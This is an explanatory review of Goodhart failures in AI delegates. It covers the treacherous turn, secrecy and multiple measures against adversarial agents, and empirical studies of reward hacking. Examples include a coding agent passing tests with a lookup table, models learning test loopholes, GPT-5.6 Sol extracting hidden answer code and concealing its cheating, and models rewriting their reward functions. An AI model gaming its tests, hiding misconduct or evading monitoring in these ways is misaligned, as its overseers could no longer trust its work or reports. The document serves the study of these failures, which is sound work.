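A principal who tested stronger and stronger agents would see only honest work and rising value up to a capability of 25. The agent with a capability of 45 is worth no more to the principal than the one with 16. Wang and Huang see this as an economic mechanism for the treacherous turn, since the agent's goal stays the same while its options change. Unlike the delegate in Garrabrant's account, the agent doesn't have to plan a betrayal or hide anything while it is weak.

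The threshold depends on the shape of the returns. If the first bit of effort to weaken the evaluator were extremely profitable, as the first bit of work is in this case, agents would do some of it at every level of capability. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their argument is partial. They haven't shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation behaves as the argument requires, and they call their assumption that evaluation gets worse as agents get more capable plausible rather than undeniable.

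### Secrecy and additional measures

Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret, as when an employer doesn't tell employees which metrics it uses to evaluate them. In the eight-state example, the agent has to know whether X is +1 or −1. If it guesses correctly half the time, it gets its way in half of the principal's choices, which is no better than doing nothing. With 90% accuracy, it gets its way in 90% of them.

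Garrabrant doubts that secrecy would work against superintelligent adversaries. A capable agent could infer the proxy from the principal's past decisions. If there are 1,024 plausible proxies and each decision rules out half of those that remain, ten decisions are enough to identify it. The principal can hardly keep the proxy secret from the delegate itself, because the delegate needs M, or a reward based on M, to raise it. The principal can at most hide a separate measure for checking.

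Using several measures makes manipulation harder. Suppose the principal has ten measures and an outsider needs one unit of effort to fake each one. An outsider with three units succeeds 30% of the time if the principal picks one measure at random, and always fails if the principal requires a good result on all ten. An outsider with ten units succeeds under either rule. Requiring ten good results will also exclude many honest candidates who happen to do badly on one.

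Manheim and Garrabrant note that using multiple metrics leads to dynamics similar to those of using one. Any combination the principal chooses is a new proxy with its own error. A second measure held in reserve is no longer a reliable check either, because an adversary that knows about both measures can choose an option that scores too high on both.

Changing the measures periodically forces an agent to learn the new ones, but an agent that can predict the next change can prepare for it. In the fixed-evaluator model, adding measures helps by covering more of what the principal cares about. Wang and Huang warn that adding measures could be self-defeating in the Campbell regime, where a capable agent might weaken the evaluator faster than the principal can improve it.

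### A simple proxy, optimized very hard

Garrabrant's other suggestion is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that adversaries have little or no control over the result. In the Mars example, the principal would ask for the plan that gets there fastest. An adversary might add something harmful to a plan, but if the addition takes time, a plan without it will be faster. For example, if the addition is building a superintelligent AI, that may well take longer than building a rocket.

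Suppose the fastest honest plan takes 200 days, and a harmful addition makes a plan five days longer. A weak search may find an honest plan that takes 230 days and a harmful one that takes 205, and choose the harmful one. A search that covers every plan will choose the honest one that takes 200. In this case, more optimization makes the principal safer from the adversary.

The method fails if the harmful addition takes no extra time. For example, a plan could include an instruction that takes effect only after the landing, and the search would not reject the plan for being slower. A more capable adversary will be better at finding such additions.

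The fastest plan is also probably dangerous even without an adversary. Garrabrant expects it to involve acceleration that people could not withstand and nanobots (microscopic robots) that never switch off. He stresses that this "is not a good plan" and says he offers it only because he has nothing else. It also conflicts with mild optimization, since the principal would have to push M as far as possible to keep out adversaries but hold back to avoid extremal failure.

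Nobody has found a general remedy for adversarial Goodhart. Secrecy and additional measures work best when the principal understands more than the adversary does, but a delegate more capable than its principal has that advantage instead.

### Does a delegate have to look for flaws?

Some researchers think this picture assumes a badly designed delegate. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner criticized designs in which one part of a system, the proposer, suggests plans and another, the grader, evaluates them. A proposer that aims only for high evaluations will search for plans that fool the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could resist being fooled by a proposer of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter. He thought adding more graders or a smarter one would not help, because the design sets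 two parts of the system against each other.

Turner compares two imaginary children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, so he has a reason to look for ways to deceive her. The other cares about working hard itself. When he realizes that talking to his friends about a video game will distract him in mathematics, he leaves to discuss a homework problem. He evaluates his plans, but he isn't searching for the plan he would rate most highly. Turner concludes that a delegate that cares about the goal itself would have no reason to exploit errors in its own judgement.

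One critic replied that this moves the difficulty to the training. The mother might accidentally teach the child to value difficult work, so that he takes harder courses and gets worse grades. Similarly, developers who want an AI to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for a picture of diamonds. It would then pursue pictures, without having to deceive an evaluator. The critic also argued that a good grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan and reject any plan that involved looking for the grader's errors.

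Turner answered that values, unlike a grader, don't have to be perfect. A person can love their mother without an exact definition of love, but a search for the highest-rated plan can be ruined if the grader badly overrates just one of an enormous number of plans. His critic doubted that the contrast was so sharp. An AI that makes diamonds might discover a cheaper process that leaves impurities, and then have to decide whether the results still count as diamonds. Its search for efficiency would also test the limits of its concept of a diamond.

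A related debate concerned "liemonds", imaginary objects that an agent's learned value function mistakes for diamonds and that are much easier to make. One participant expected a capable planner to discover them because they would receive very high scores. Another replied that the agent would try to make diamonds, not to maximize its value function's output, so it would use methods that had produced diamonds in training and would have no particular reason to investigate liemonds.

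The second participant compared this to picking the best of 10,000 pictures from a program that generates natural-looking faces. Even if the face detector scoring them is flawed, the winners will probably be real-looking faces, whereas an unrestricted search over pixels could find meaningless patterns with higher scores. The other participant agreed, but pointed out that this is safe only up to a certain amount of optimization. If one generated picture in a billion fools the detector, a search through 10,000 will almost certainly miss it, but a search through ten billion will probably find one.

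Turner's distinction matters most when a delegate's only aim is a high M, because a delegate that doesn't want a high M for its own sake has less reason to search for errors. The distinction offers less protection against adversaries, because outsiders can still look for flaws in the delegate's judgement. Turner accepts that somebody who controlled what the hard-working child saw could fool him. The principal also still has to train the delegate with a proxy. If training instils a different goal by mistake, that goal is a W, and a delegate that understands its situation has a reason to pass the principal's tests.

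## Do more capable AI systems exploit proxies more?

In MIRI's rough ordering, regressional failures appear first as optimization power rises, followed by causal, extremal and finally adversarial ones. This implies that a principal who has solved the problems of a weak delegate may face new ones with a stronger delegate. MIRI reports no experiments to support the ordering, but several later studies are relevant to it.

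### What would count as evidence

One would test the claim by keeping the proxy fixed and making the delegate stronger in steps. If MIRI is right, G should at first rise with M, but more slowly. Next, the delegate should find ways of raising M that don't affect G. Later G should start to fall, and the strongest delegates should behave differently when they expect an evaluation. It would count against the claim if weak delegates often showed the later failures, or if delegates kept getting stronger without showing a new kind of failure.

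The position of causal failures looks doubtful even without experiments, because someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain is hardly optimizing at all. The claim also treats power as a single quantity, although a delegate can grow stronger in only some respects.

MIRI's ordering concerns which failures become possible, so it doesn't imply that a stronger delegate exploits its proxy more often. A delegate that gets better at cheating usually gets better at honest work too, which may give it less reason to cheat.

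### Simulated agents with faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards to serve as M and compared each with a true reward, G. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

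Larger networks usually achieved a higher M and often a lower G. G fell for five of the nine rewards, and for four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. Four rewards included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and G fell for only one of these. The other five measured something different from G, or measured it in too small an area, and G fell for four of them.

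In one traffic setting, G rewarded short commutes and M rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

Pan and colleagues don't sort their results into the four variants. By the test used here, the traffic failure is causal, since commutes are normally short when traffic happens to flow quickly. But it appeared suddenly and only in larger networks, as MIRI expects of extremal failures. The pandemic setting fits the extremal variant better. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low but caused political damage that M left out.

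Two other kinds of capability had effects that a principal watching only M would not have noticed. When Pan and colleagues gave a traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, M stayed about the same while G fell. More accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic setting.

Greater capability also helped in one case. A Riverraid reward encouraged agents to survive for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and G was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which gave them a high M without flying.

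### Fitted curves for language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how G changes as a language model optimizes a learned reward. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as a stand-in for G. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its outputs and used these as M.

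They optimized M by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. If G starts at 0, the curves they fitted are

best-of-n sampling: G = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend partly on the size of the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, G peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, G peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, where it still held.

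Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher score on the goal, G, and gained less from optimization. But G peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between the proxy, M, and G was also nearly the same. They had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy substantially faster. With only two sizes, the experiment could easily have missed a trend.

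The size of the proxy made a clearer difference, with larger reward models withstanding more optimization. This is a change in the principal's measure, so it is not evidence about stronger delegates. The pattern may also not hold when reward models differ in more than size. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight publicly available reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one is good and the other exploits a weakness. The models favoured the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

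Gao and colleagues also relate their curves to the four variants.

- They attribute the difference between the slope of M and the constant α to regressional Goodhart, which with independent normal noise could not make G fall on its own.
- Extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for the β term, in their view, because optimization produces answers unlike those on which the reward model was trained.
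- Causal Goodhart, such as a reward model's preference for long answers, would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.
- They don't expect adversarial Goodhart to appear at all, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that the formulas may break down for models that can.

On this reading, regressional losses come first and extremal losses dominate later, as MIRI suggests. But in the best-of-n formula, βd² must be small relative to αd when d is small and grow relative to it as d increases, whatever the two terms represent. The curve also doesn't separate causal failures from regressional ones, so it can't show where causal failures belong.

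Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula predicts that if developers retrain the reward model on fresh feedback at k equally spaced points along the way, G will be βd log k higher than without retraining. The part they call regressional doesn't change. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances from each round can be added together, so it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

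### Better coding models and longer searches

Developers increasingly judge AI-written programs by whether they pass automated tests, because there is too much code to read. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a short program that reads a data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that checked whether those features worked together as specified. The visible pass rate is M, the hidden pass rate stands in for G, and Zhao and colleagues call the difference the reward hacking gap.

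They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Nearly all models passed almost every visible test, but weaker models failed many more hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates therefore shrank as capability increased, though even the strongest models had one. The gap was larger for longer programs. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, with wide scatter.

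The result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that stronger models exploit proxies more. Almost every model passes the visible tests, so the gap is little more than the share of hidden tests that a model fails. A model that can't get the parts of a database to work together will have a large gap even if it never looks for a shortcut. When Zhao and colleagues examined the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. The most common failure was code that handled each feature separately and broke when a user combined them, which is mostly a regressional problem.

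One of the rare exploits shows a causal failure. An agent asked to write a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up each test and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it had a higher M.

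Longer searches generally didn't close the gap, and the worst cases often became more severe. Zhao and colleagues found a stronger effect in an earlier study, included as an appendix. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. M was the speed of each program on its own, and G was the speed of a larger system that used it. M improved without an improvement in G in 26.4% of tasks after ten steps and 57.8% after a hundred.

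The more capable model wrote programs whose visible scores better reflected their real quality, while extra search steps gave a given model more chances to find a program whose visible score overstated its quality. MIRI's claim is about optimization power applied to a proxy, so comparing shorter and longer searches tests it more directly than comparing models.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds less hacking in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters. Better rewards reduced hacking too, and by more in larger models. The best combination of size, reward and training data still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

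### Learning what the tests miss

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found the opposite relationship with model size. They trained language models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole lets a program pass by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

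They also showed each model a fixed set of hacked answers and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether limited tests would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. The PRIME score, named after the paper's title, is the share of these answers for which the model responded clearly to all three questions. Two other language models judged the responses.

| Parameters | PRIME score after training | Share of the model's own answers that were hacks |
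|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the share of hacks rises by about 18 percentage points per doubling in size, and between 7 and 14 billion it rises by 17. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold in size, but the results for these three sizes fit steady growth just as well.

The 14-billion-parameter model developed the relevant abilities in stages. It began to judge whether answers were correct after about 27 training steps, to predict what the tests would accept after 47, and to explain how an exploit worked after 103. It began hacking frequently only at around step 164. Early in training, it tended to describe a hacked answer as a real solution. By step 200, it acknowledged in 74% of cases that the answer was wrong.

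This is still causal Goodhart, because the model needs no aim beyond a high M. But it does acquire an adversary's understanding of its evaluator, and weaker evidence suggests that it acquires other aims too. Versions of the model with higher PRIME scores also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Both the PRIME score and the rate of misaligned answers rose during training, so one need not have caused the other, although Beigi and colleagues point out that the PRIME score rose about 45 steps earlier.

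### Exploits that even small models find

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, for language models. The agent sees the grid as text and receives an observed reward, M. A hidden reward, G, measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to increase M. Before training, all four did badly on both rewards, with no gap between M and G comparable to the one that appeared at every size after training.

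In the Boat Race puzzle, the agent should complete laps of a track, but M rewards it for crossing arrows in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth across one arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, M reached about 22 while G stayed near 0, compared with about 50 for an agent that completes laps. This causal failure required very little capability.

In another puzzle, a shorter path crosses a square that the agent ought to avoid, but crossing it lowers M only if a supervisor is present. At 7 billion parameters, two of three training runs ended with an M of about 25 and a G of about 10. At 14 billion, M was about 40 and G about 25, so the larger model achieved more of what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between M and G as narrowing, though by these rounded figures it is about 15 at both sizes. They had to end the 14-billion runs on these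 two puzzles before training had fully settled, so the final figures could differ.

They attribute the failures to the models' initial competence. A language model can read the grid, so it quickly finds a nearby reward, and training reinforces that behaviour before the model has tried anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it.

The models in this study and in the one by Beigi and colleagues overlap in size and come from the same Qwen2.5 family. Yet even the smallest exploited Boat Race, while the smallest coding model rarely hacked. The most likely reason is that the coding exploit is harder to find. Stepping back onto an arrow is obvious, but making an object equal to everything requires some knowledge of how a programming language compares values. In Pan and colleagues' traffic setting, only larger networks discovered that stopping the car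 increased their reward. All three failures are causal, but they appear at quite different levels of capability. The difficulty of finding an exploit therefore seems to be a better predictor of when it appears than its Goodhart variant.

Parameter counts can also be misleading. Çağatan and Zhao tested two versions of a 235-billion-parameter model on Boat Race without training either on the puzzle. The version built for extended reasoning completed laps and scored 48.4 on G, while the ordinary version scored −9.1. Telling the ordinary version to complete laps raised its score only to 22.0. In another puzzle, G rewarded agents for not avoiding a square that could shut them down. The reasoning version scored well by accident, because it mistook the square for something to collect and walked onto it.

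### When cheating determines the result

Cheating can also make capability hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

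| Treatment of attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts to cheat removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

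GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same software, but it was probably not the most capable. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's usual estimate put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR also judged, from other benchmarks and the general trend, that its software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. METR notes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

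Most of this cheating is causal Goodhart, since the model passes without doing the task. Some of the behaviour METR describes is closer to adversarial, because the model also concealed its misconduct. OpenAI had also found incidents of deception and attempts to get around restrictions when it monitored the model's use inside the company.

### Separating ability from training

A model that exploits its proxy less often may be unable to find exploits, or its developers may have trained it not to use them. Beigi and colleagues offer some evidence for distinguishing these explanations. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had a PRIME score of 0.82, the highest of the models compared. Yet 48% of its answers were hacks, a smaller share than for the other instruction-tuned models of about that size. They suggest that the model's safety training partly suppressed the hacking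 without removing the ability.

They tested this separation more directly by changing the reward during training. At around step 180, when 40% of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers were hacks, they began rewarding it for passing the complete tests. The share fell to 3%, but the PRIME score hardly changed. When they brought back the incomplete tests 80 steps later, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, whereas it had originally taken 164. The model had stopped using the exploits under the better reward, but it could still recognize them.

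Conversely, it seems possible to reduce exploitation without reducing competence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports success with two methods. One gives the model a written list of principles against reward hacking. The other adjusts the model's internal activity when that activity moves in a direction associated with hacking. Neither method appears to have made the models less capable.

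Comparisons between commercial models are hard to interpret because the models differ in both ability and training. In SpecBench, the stronger models might do better partly because their developers discouraged shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of cheating could similarly come from its training. Experiments that vary model size while keeping the training method the same partly avoid this problem, but their results conflict. Beigi and colleagues found more hacking in larger models, Gao and colleagues found almost no difference, and Çağatan and Zhao found that the gap persisted.

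The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that models can exploit their specifications and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions. It discusses a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions, although nobody had trained them to do that. They did so in less than 1% of cases, but later harmlessness training did not eliminate the behaviour.

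### How often and how much

Even with an accurate rate of exploitation, the principal doesn't know how much G will fall. Suppose a weak delegate exploits its proxy in one task out of five and lowers G by 2 units each time. A stronger delegate does so in one task out of 50 but lowers G by 100 units each time. The stronger delegate lowers G by an average of 2 units per task, five times the weak delegate's average of 0.4.

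In the graphics-processor experiments, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest hacking rate of the three models, 70.5%, compared with 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But it also had the largest average difference between the improvement in M and the improvement in G, 0.96 compared with 0.70, though these averages are uncertain enough that the order could be due to chance. None of these studies measures how the harm from a single exploit changes as models are given more important work.

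A low rate of misconduct is hardest to interpret if models can hide what they do. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed much less misconduct, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks outside testers can't settle this by testing a model before release, because they would need extensive access to the developer's internal systems.
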